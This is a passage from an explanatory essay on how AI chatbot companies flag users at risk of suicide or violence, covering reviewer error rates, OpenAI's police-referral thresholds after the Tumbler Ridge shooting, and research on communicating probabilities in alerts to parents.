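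The company now sends about 2,214 alerts, and 55% of them are right. But the reviewers wrongly dismiss 135 people at risk, in addition to the 150 the classifier missed, so the company sends no alert for 285 of the 1,500 people at risk.

With a threshold of 5%, the reviewers' dismissals are correct, because only 1.5% of the people whose flags they dismiss are at risk. Someone who would accept more than about 67 false alarms for each correct alert should want the company to skip the review. With a threshold of 50%, alerts would do more harm than good without review and are just worth sending with it.

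This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the classifier's, and they probably aren't. The harmless conversations that reach reviewers are the ones the classifier wrongly flagged, such as a realistic short story or a joke without any sign that it is one, and many of these will fool a person as well. If reviewers approve 30% of the wrong flags instead of 10%, the share of alerts that are right drops from 55% to 29%. A company that measured its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary chats would not notice the problem.

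Experts also disagree about what counts as a correct flag, especially when the danger is to other people. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a classifier flags conversations and a slower model rechecks them for exaggeration, metaphor and accounts of past events. The system's flags were checked against five licensed psychologists' labels for 662 simulated conversations. If one psychologist's concern was enough to count a conversation as risky, 84% of the system's danger-to-others flags were correct. If a majority had to agree, only 55% were. For self-harm flags, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

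The system's output was the same in both counts, so the whole drop came from how the researchers settled disagreements among the psychologists. A company with one reviewer per case would presumably refer different people to the police depending on which reviewer was on shift.

### How review works in practice

For a time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By the time OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team with the power to ban accounts was receiving the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others.

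OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of the current process. Reviewers read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or act on a breach of the rules. The small share of cases with signs of serious real-world harm are investigated further. In these investigations, staff assess the risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

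OpenAI says much less about speed. It aims to finish Trusted Contact reviews in under an hour but doesn't say how often it does. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has millions of messages to search and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A backlog matters because B shrinks with time. If an alert about something a person typed on Monday night arrives on Thursday, the person may already have recovered or died.

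In the running example, the classifier flags 11,335 people per million users every week. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, a company with one million users needs about 47 full-time reviewers, and a company with 900 million needs about 42,500. Since OpenAI described its team as small, it must send a much smaller share of its users to review than the example does. Unless its classifier is far better than the invented one, it can do that only by raising the score that triggers a review, which means missing more people. A company in this position may choose its threshold by how many chats its staff can read, without weighing H against B.

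Outsiders can't easily tell which stage is failing, and each fault would need a different repair. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that Common Sense Media's testers got no alerts on more than a dozen accounts. The classifier may have missed the messages, reviewers may have dismissed them, or the cases may have been stuck in a queue.

### The thresholds companies have stated

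The companies discussed here describe their alert thresholds in words, and none has published one as a probability. The wording is stricter when the recipient has more power. Meta alerts a supervising parent even when a reviewer finds the teenager's intent ambiguous. It sets a higher bar for alerting the emergency services, to whom it reports Facebook and Instagram posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide. In July 2026 it was building a way to also report conversations with Meta AI that suggest someone is at imminent risk.

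Such a rule implies a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable for each correct alert. If a reviewer calls a case ambiguous when they think the chance of real intent is 30%, Meta is accepting at least 2.3 false alarms for each correct alert to a parent. That seems a modest number for a warning about suicide, and many parents would accept more. But another reviewer may use "ambiguous" for a 5% chance, which would mean accepting at least 19.

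OpenAI may notify a parent when there are possible signs of acute distress, and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not tell third parties about most bans for violence. "Credible" refers roughly, and vaguely, to probability, while "imminent" refers to time. A company could be 60% sure that someone will attack a school next year and still conclude that the risk is not imminent.

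A sensible reason to require imminence is that an attack months away leaves time for gentler measures, and the police should come last. This argument is weaker for a chatbot company, which may have no gentler measure available. It can't send a counsellor or talk to a school, and if an adult user has named no trusted contact, it can only reply carefully, ban the account or call the police.

### Tumbler Ridge

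On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

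According to a lawsuit described in *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026), a user told OpenAI's chatbot about violent thoughts in spring 2025. In June of that year, OpenAI's software flagged her account after conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

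Some employees had thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*. Who overruled them is now disputed in court. In its lawsuit, British Columbia blames OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that such concerns played a part, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

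After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after the attack, when her name became public. In *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter’s conversations with ChatGPT*, McIntyre (2026) reports that court records show her use of the chatbot went from writing violent fantasies to discussing attacks on real places.

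In a letter, O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria for referral more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without typing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so it may have begun loosening them before the attack. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. That spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

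OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in its public criteria, which is odd because the company says it would now refer an account whose owner later carried out an attack. Either its reviewers now read the word loosely, or they would have judged the danger imminent in June 2025, eight months before the attack, and been wrong about the timing.

In December 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also pointed out that ChatGPT had refused more than 1,800 of the user's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those counts support OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT responded appropriately, but they also show how many warning signs one user can leave. OpenAI also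 said that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any of the people suing, according to EconoTimes. If so, a rule that required a named target would have ruled out an alert on nearly everything she wrote.

### What one disaster can show about a threshold

Survivors who sued in September accused OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI clearly did make a decision, but knowing the outcome makes it seem easier than it is to establish whether that decision was a bad one given what OpenAI knew in June 2025.

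Any threshold above zero will miss some dangerous people. The example system misses 285 people even with a good classifier and good reviewers, and its designers might still have chosen the best threshold available. So a single miss can't show that a threshold was too high. Judging that would require knowing how many other accounts looked as worrying as Van Rootselaar's but were not followed by violence.

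Suppose there were 1,000 accounts like hers, and one of the owners went on to kill. Referring them all would have led to 999 needless police contacts. If there were only ten such accounts, it would have led to nine. Many people would accept either number of needless contacts to save eight lives, but 999 is much harder to accept. The choice is harder still if referrals don't always work. If the police would have stopped one such attacker in ten, referring groups of 1,000 accounts would lead to 9,990 needless contacts for each attack prevented. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had had the opportunity to alert the authorities and potentially prevent the attack. Prevention was uncertain because the police would have had to act on a report about violent messages and keep the danger in check for eight months.

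The false alarms are invisible because journalists and courts read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats after the killings, but nobody unseals the chats of someone who wrote violent stories in June 2025 and then went to college. Anyone who reads the Tumbler Ridge records now also knows how they end, which makes early hints look like clear warnings. Readers can also see messages from the second account that reviewers in June could not have read. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned.

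Some criticism of OpenAI doesn't depend on hindsight, though. The employees who wanted to call the police formed their opinion before anyone had died, so the June debate is better evidence against OpenAI than the attack is. That evidence would be stronger if we knew how often the same employees had recommended referrals for people who turned out to be harmless. The second account was a failure whatever the threshold for referral, because OpenAI had already decided that this user should not be on ChatGPT. The case also shows that a rule that requires a target, a method and a date can exclude a real attacker.

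OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is weaker evidence that the new criteria are good, because any company can loosen a rule until it covers the one case it already knows about. It matters more how many other people OpenAI would refer to the police under the looser rule. OpenAI could find out by mixing the June 2025 chats with those of several hundred other accounts it flagged that year, removing the names, and asking experts who don't recognise the case which accounts they would refer. If nearly all of them chose this account and few of the others, the old threshold was a mistake that better judgment would have avoided. If they also chose half of the others, avoiding the mistake would have meant referring many more people to the police.

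Giansante concludes instead that companies should not set this threshold at all. Banks have to report suspicious transactions and health professionals have to report some dangerous patients, but a chatbot company decides for itself and faces no penalty for getting it wrong, so its incentives favour doing nothing. This is a good argument for letting an elected legislature choose the values of H and B, which are moral judgments with consequences for the public. But if a law punished companies only for failing to report attackers, they would protect themselves by reporting almost everyone, which would harm people who would never appear in a court case.

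### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI has released one figure relevant to its current threshold for contacting the police. On 30 October 2026, it disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI has over 900 million weekly users, so it made about one referral for every 4.5 million users.

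As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also did not say how many conversations it had reviewed to make them. Without that information, OpenAI could have been right in nine out of ten referrals or in only one. Readers also cannot tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals, which is the most important question after Tumbler Ridge.

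OpenAI supported its claim with two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The man was still contesting the case when OpenAI presented it as a success. The referral may have saved the child's life, or it may have been a false alarm that put an innocent man in custody.

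According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. It volunteered more cases to the police in three months than it received government requests for content in six. Over the same half-year, it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation material, more than 300 times the rate of its police referrals. The law requires those reports, and a reviewer can usually confirm what an image shows, whereas a referral about violence depends on a guess about what someone intends to do.

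In early 2027, OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports, covering July to December 2026. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The company is also adding responses short of calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on hurting another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. The company is working on alerts that would tell parents about such pauses. If the person is not in fact a threat, these steps do less harm than a police visit, so OpenAI can justify taking them when the probability of violence is lower.

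When the police visit someone and nothing happens afterwards, even a detailed report would not fully show whether the referral was a false alarm or prevented an attack. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need to learn what officers found when they arrived, such as a weapon, a written plan or someone who was only writing a novel. It would also need to count those findings for every referral, including those that reflect badly on it.

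## Saying how likely it is

A company that sends an alert has to choose how to express the probability that its inference is correct. The email that OpenAI sent during Common Sense Media's test used the word "may", which applies to anything possible. A parent could reasonably take it to mean a 2% chance or an 80% chance. OpenAI could have used a more definite phrase, such as "a small chance", or given a number.

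### Words

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him what odds they had meant. One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between.

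Kent and a colleague responded with a table that matched phrases to probabilities. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant about 75%, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5 points. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things whose odds they couldn't estimate, and he listed "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms for it. By that rule, "may" was the right word for OpenAI's email only if the company couldn't estimate the odds that the prompt was about suicide or self-harm.

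Kent gave up trying to get his colleagues to adopt the table, but several organisations now have their own tables, which don't match. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would call a 12% chance "unlikely". Under the current American intelligence standard, it would be "very unlikely". In Kent's table, it is at the top of the range for "almost certainly not". A father who read that his daughter was almost certainly not suicidal would probably go back to sleep. But if the chance were 12%, anyone willing to accept 20 false alarms for each correct alert would want him to check on her.

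Publishing a table of what each phrase means doesn't ensure that readers will interpret the phrases that way. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study in which Budescu and his colleagues showed eight sentences from IPCC reports to almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages. The participants estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than it did. One group always saw the numerical range beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their answers were closer to the official meanings and more similar across languages.

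An alert needs to give the probability as a number in the sentence itself. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which 924 people read sentences from American intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant. With words alone, their ranges overlapped the official ranges for those phrases by 32% on average. When the official range was in brackets after the phrase, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to the full table raised it only to 39%, and a pop-up under the mouse pointer raised it to 40%, largely because fewer than half of the people offered either one ever used it. Companies tend to keep alerts short and put the details behind a link or a tap. If they put the probability there too, many recipients will never see it.

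Words for small risks are particularly likely to mislead. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of research on medicine leaflets, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its probability at 18% on average, while those who read the numerical equivalent put it at 2.1%. For "common", the averages were 34.2% and 8.1%. Experiments cited in *Lost in Translation* found that people tend to read a phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is very bad, so an alert about suicide could produce an even larger error.

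The average can also hide wide disagreement. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people who used avalanche forecasts in Scotland took "possible" to mean about 35% on average, but the answers for the three phrases tested covered almost the whole probability scale. A company could choose a phrase that the average parent reads correctly and still badly frighten some parents and reassure others. In Kent's day, Wark surveyed readers and writers of intelligence reports for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they broadly agreed about "probable" and its near equivalents but disagreed about many of the other expressions.

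Two phrases can also suggest similar numbers but have different effects. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "it is unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". British participants in the first experiment took the phrases to mean about 19% and 15%. But when they had to complete a sentence about a flood by choosing a reason, 91% of those who read "unlikely" chose one for why the flood would not happen, against 21% of those who read "a small possibility". Participants in later experiments tended to think that an "unlikely" forecast had less evidence behind it. Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

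If a company must describe a 12% chance in words, "there is a small chance that your daughter is at risk" is better than "it is unlikely that your daughter is at risk". The second prompts her father to think of reasons why she is fine, and he can usually find some. A number may also focus readers on the risk. When Juanchich and colleagues gave the probability as 10–33%, participants focused on the possibility that the event would happen, as they did with "a small probability".

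People who write warnings often resist using numbers because numbers look more scientific than the judgment behind them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose staff raised this objection when their director asked them to add figures such as "1/10" to their phrases. Over an eight-year trial, the staff got used to adding the figures and paid more attention to the judgments they were making. The objection is sound if no data supports the number. But a company that can't defend "12%" can't defend "a small chance" either, and the vaguer phrase makes the mistake harder to catch.

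If a company lets a language model draft its alerts, the model might write "may" about one person and "is likely to" about another with the same score. The company could prevent this by using fixed wording and inserting the recalibrated probability.

### Percentages and natural frequencies

The company in the running example could tell a father about the flag on his daughter's chats in any of these ways:

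- "There is a small chance that your daughter is at risk of suicide."
- "There is a 12% chance that your daughter is at risk of suicide."
- "Of every 100 people whose chats we flag in this way, about 12 are at risk of suicide and about 88 are not."

The third is a *natural frequency*, a risk given as a count of people. Its main advantage here is that it shows what the number refers to. A father who reads "12%" has to work out that it comes from a group of people, most of whom were fine. He could even mistake it for a measure of how suicidal his daughter is. With the third wording, he can see which group she is in and ask whether she is like the 12 or the 88. However, it is longer, which matters in a text message.

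The best-known evidence for natural frequencies comes from asking people to calculate a probability, which is harder than reading one already calculated. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked 60 students at the University of Salzburg to work out what a positive result meant in 15 problems. In the probability version of a problem about breast cancer screening, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of those who have it test positive, and so do 9.6% of those who don't. In the frequency version, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of the 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. Either way, 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%. The students solved 16% of the problems with the standard set of probabilities and 46% with frequencies. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if the answer was right and the student's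 notes showed valid reasoning.

Frequencies help because they leave less to calculate. In the running example, 30 of every 20,000 users are at risk, and the system flags 27 of them. It also flags about 200 of the others, so 27 of the roughly 227 people flagged are at risk, or about 12%. Someone who starts from the percentages (0.15%, 90% and 1%) first has to multiply the 90% and the 1% each by the size of the group it applies to, but the counts already include those sizes.

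Writing "percent of people" instead of "probability" isn't enough. In a second experiment, with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found no advantage for wordings such as "80% of women with breast cancer will get positive mammographies" over wordings about one woman's probability. The percentages still refer to groups of very different sizes, women with cancer and women without it, and the reader has to multiply each percentage by the size of its group.

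Later research confirmed the benefit but showed that it is limited. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies improved performance on average, though by less when both versions came with pictures. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that in McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis, about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many people given frequencies had converted them back into probabilities, the form they knew from school, and so lost the benefit.

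The people who most need help may benefit least from natural frequencies. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers. Medical students did much better than the average in the meta-analysis. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, they drew the right conclusion 7% of the time from probabilities and 45% of the time from natural frequencies. Training can help even more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of a group of 160 gynaecologists correctly worked out what a positive mammogram meant, and that 87% did after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. A company can train its reviewers and product managers to do this, but it can't train every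 parent who gets an alert.

Psychologists still disagree about why frequencies help. Some believe that the human mind evolved to handle counts. Others believe that any format would work as well if it showed clearly how each group fits inside the larger one. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) argues that both sides have paid too much attention to format and too little to how people learn to reason well about probabilities. The disagreement matters little for alerts, because a count of people with the groups laid out clearly fits both explanations.

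More importantly, the father in the example doesn't have to solve the problem if the company gives him the answer. The jump from 4% to 24% measures how well people combine a base rate, a sensitivity and a false alarm rate, which the company has already done if its alert gives the final figure. There is less evidence on whether he would understand "12 of every 100" better than "12%". The review of medicine leaflets mentions two online experiments, with 148 and 137 people, which suggested that some readers may understand natural frequencies more accurately than percentages. Both formats are much better than words, and a company with enough space can give both.

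### Trust

Companies may worry that parents will stop trusting an alert system that admits how often it is wrong. In related research on official statistics, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test what happens when a source admits that a figure is uncertain (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). The results were very different when the uncertainty was expressed in numbers than when it was expressed in words.

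In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty around the figure and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. They all then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

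| | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty mentioned | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The differences between the range and the plain figure were small enough to be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, they did find that a range slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, but the range had no detectable effect on it.

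The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some of them read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw only 3.9%. In the earlier experiments, the word "estimated" on its own hadn't reduced trust either, but only because it didn't make people think the number was uncertain.

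People's existing opinions did not change these effects. In an experiment about immigration figures, participants with negative views of immigration trusted the numbers and the officials less to begin with, but an admission of uncertainty affected them in the same way as everyone else. A parent who dislikes OpenAI may therefore distrust its alerts, but including a range may not make that parent more hostile.

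The results held up in other countries. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, ran a similar experiment with 10,519 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, using a hospitalisation rate. In the published version, a verbal statement of uncertainty again reduced trust in the number more than a range did. It also slightly reduced trust in the source, but this effect was detectable only when the researchers combined all the countries. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source.

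OpenAI cautions that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing." This is a verbal warning without a number, the kind that reduced trust the most in these experiments, and recipients can't tell from it how much to doubt the alert. A figure such as "about 12 of every 100" would be more informative and might reduce trust less.

Giving the number in an alert might also reduce trust more than it did in the experiments. Readers of the BBC article learned that a figure could be off by 0.2 percentage points, while the father in the example would learn that most people flagged like his daughter are fine. That is a much bigger admission, and nobody in these experiments was reading about their own child or about a judgment made by software. The experiments give companies little reason to fear numbers in general, but they don't show how a frightened parent would react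 to this one.

The experiments in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) suggest that whether people think better of a forecaster who uses numbers or one who uses words depends partly on the outcome. When an event forecast as unlikely happened, people thought better of the forecaster who had used a number. When it didn't happen, they thought better of the one who had used words. The format made no difference for forecasts of high probability. If this carries over to alerts, a company that says "12%" would look worse than one that says "a small chance" in the 88 cases out of 100 where the person is fine, and better in the 12 where they aren't. A company that judged its wording by customer satisfaction might then drop the number, even though recipients need it to decide what to do.

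Collins and Mandel also found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A mother who reads "12%" may understand the chance and still not know whether the company thinks she should wake her son. A company that replaces a phrase with a number should also say what it is asking her to do.

### How good the estimate is

A probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In Kent's example, an officer reporting on aerial photographs says that an airfield is almost certainly military, because the only aircraft on it are military ones and its buildings resemble those of known bases. He then says that the country being photographed will probably lengthen the runway. The first judgment rests on the photographs, but the second rests on little more than logic, and the country may not have decided yet. The listener can't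 learn about this difference in evidence from "almost certainly" and "probably", which express only the odds.

American intelligence analysts and the IPCC now use two scales, one for how likely something is and another, usually called confidence, for how good the evidence is. An analyst can have low confidence that an event has a 95% chance of happening, and high confidence that it has a 12% chance if, for instance, it happened in 12% of a large number of similar cases.

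The word "confidence" is risky in alerts because engineers often use it for the classifier's score, while most other people use it for how sure someone is. A mother who reads that a company has "high confidence" in its 12% estimate could easily conclude that the company is highly confident her son is suicidal. The company can describe the evidence instead.

Suppose the company in the example had clinicians interview 1,000 flagged users and found that 120 were at risk. Its estimate would be 12%, with a margin of error from about 10% to 14%. If it had interviewed only 25 people and found 3 at risk, the estimate would still be 12%, but the margin of error would run from about 3% to 31%. In the first case, the company can write "about 12 of every 100". In the second, it would be more honest to write "somewhere between 3 and 31 of every 100, based on a small study". Van der Bles and colleagues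 tested statements close to this one, so their finding that a range reduces trust only slightly applies more directly here than to the 12% itself.

But they also found that people paid little attention to how wide the range was. When they doubled or halved it, participants thought the figure was about as uncertain as before. A parent may therefore react to "between 10 and 14" much as they would to "between 3 and 31", unless the company explains in words that the second estimate is rough.

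Evidence about the individual can also be strong or weak. Suppose two teenagers each have a 12% chance of being at risk. The company has seen one ambiguous message from the first, who opened an account yesterday. It has seen six months of chats from the second, with some alarming passages and many signs that she is all right. A company that sends alerts above 5% should send one about each of them, since the decision depends only on the probability. But a short conversation with the first teenager could easily move the estimate to 1% or 60%, whereas one with the second is less likely to change it much. Telling the first teenager's parents "We have seen only one message" helps them judge how much they could learn by talking to their child, which they can't judge from "12%" alone.

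### A verdict or only the evidence

The 12% in the example combines the flag with the base rate among all users. A company knows far more than a parent about how often its flags are right, but usually far less about the child. A parent may know that the girl has been sleeping badly and giving away her belongings, or that she has spent the week on a short story about a suicide. The company could therefore leave out its verdict and report only how strong its evidence is, so that the parent can combine that evidence with everything else they know.

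Bayes' rule does this most easily in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

The example's likelihood ratio of 90 raises the chance that an average user is at risk from 0.15% to 12%. Suppose a mother already thought there was a 5% chance her son was at risk. Her odds before the flag were 1 to 19, so afterwards they should be 90 to 19, or about 83%.

If the company tells this mother that the chance is 12%, she may raise her estimate from 5% to 12% and plan to talk to her son at the weekend, even though she should talk to him now. That figure is correct for flagged users as a group, but it is far too low for her son because it leaves out what she had noticed.

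It can also be far too high. Suppose that her son is writing a story about suicide, so that the system would flag his chats half the time even if he were fine. If the system would still flag him 90% of the time if he were at risk, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 90% divided by 50%, which is 1.8. The flag is then almost worthless as evidence:

| Starting point | Chance before the flag | Likelihood ratio | Chance after the flag |
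|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.15% | 90 | 12% |
| Average user writing a story about suicide | 0.15% | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| Child whose parent was already worried | 5% | 90 | 83% |
| Child whose parent was already worried, writing a story about suicide | 5% | 1.8 | 9% |

The same flag can mean anything from 0.3% to 83%, depending on facts that a parent may know and the company may not.

These figures apply to a flag that goes straight to a parent. If the reviewers described earlier pass 90% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent of the classifier's, a reviewed alert has a likelihood ratio of 90 × 9, or 810. The company would have to report this figure, since the parent receives the reviewed alert.

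### When the multiplication is valid

Multiplying the mother's odds by 90 assumes that her reasons for worry and the flag are *conditionally independent*. This means that among boys who are at risk, the system is as likely to flag those whose mothers are worried as those whose mothers aren't, and the same is true among boys who are fine.

The assumption often fails. A boy who is gloomy but in no danger will probably be gloomy both at dinner and in his chats, so he will worry his mother and be wrongly flagged more often than other boys. Suppose the system wrongly flags 5% of boys like him instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and his mother's estimate should rise from 5% to about 49% instead of 83%. The assumption also fails for the story about suicide, which makes a false flag 50 times as likely.

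The mother would also count the same evidence twice if her 5% came from reading the messages that set off the flag. If she had no view until the alert arrived and then decides the chance must have been 5% all along because he has seemed quiet lately, the alert has probably already influenced her estimate. She would have to remember what she thought before the alert, which is hard for anyone who has just had a shock.

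A parent's estimate is also not always better than the base rate. Sophie Rottenberg's parents knew her well, but at first they put her anxiety and poor sleep down to job hunting. If an alert gives only the evidence, a parent who is badly wrong has no other estimate to compare with his own. For example, a father who puts his daughter's chance of being at risk at 1 in 10,000 would raise it to only 0.9% after a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90. If the company had given its own figure, he would at least have learned that 12 of every 100 people flagged are at risk, and he might have wondered why he thought his daughter was so much safer than the rest.

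### Lessons from the courtroom

Forensic scientists have argued about the same choice for decades. Many think a DNA expert should tell the court only how much more probable the match is if the defendant left the sample than if somebody else did. The jury has heard about the alibi and the motive, and the expert hasn't, so the jury should decide how probable guilt was without the DNA. An expert who said the defendant was probably the source would be assuming a starting probability that the jury might not share.

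The weakness of this approach is that jurors have to do the rest of the calculation. Suppose that a match is a million times as probable if the defendant left the sample as if someone else did, and that without the DNA he is no more likely a suspect than any of 5 million other people. After the match, the odds that he is the source are 1,000,000 to 5,000,000, or about a 17% chance. Jurors can very easily hear the same evidence as "there is only a one in a million chance that he is innocent". This mistake, which lawyers call the *prosecutor's fallacy*, confuses the probability of the evidence if he is innocent with the probability that he is innocent given the evidence.

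The students in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's first experiment often made a similar mistake. Of the 433 answers they gave with the standard set of probabilities, only 69 were correct. In 99, they used the sensitivity as their answer, sometimes adjusting it by up to five percentage points. In another 30, they subtracted the false alarm rate from the sensitivity. In the running example, these shortcuts would give a parent 90% and 89%, when the right answer for an average user is 12%.

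Mentioning the number 90 in an alert could cause the same confusion. "Chats like your son's are 90 times as common among people at risk as among other people" is accurate, but a parent could easily read it as a 90% chance, or conclude that his risk is now 90 times what it was. For an average user, the second reading gives roughly the right answer, since 90 times 0.15% is 13.5%. For the boy whose mother started with an estimate of 5%, it gives an impossible 450%. Some forensic laboratories replace the ratio with a phrase such as "moderate support", but this brings back the problems of expressing likelihood in words, and a juror or parent still has to combine the phrase with everything else they know.

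Natural frequencies are more promising. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, they help judges, lawyers and law students understand what a DNA match means, particularly when presented with pictures. They would also suit alerts, because a parent has to combine the company's evidence with their own knowledge, and natural frequencies raised the success rate on that kind of problem from 4% to 24%. Since 24% is still low, the company should do the arithmetic for a few common situations and let the parent pick the closest one.

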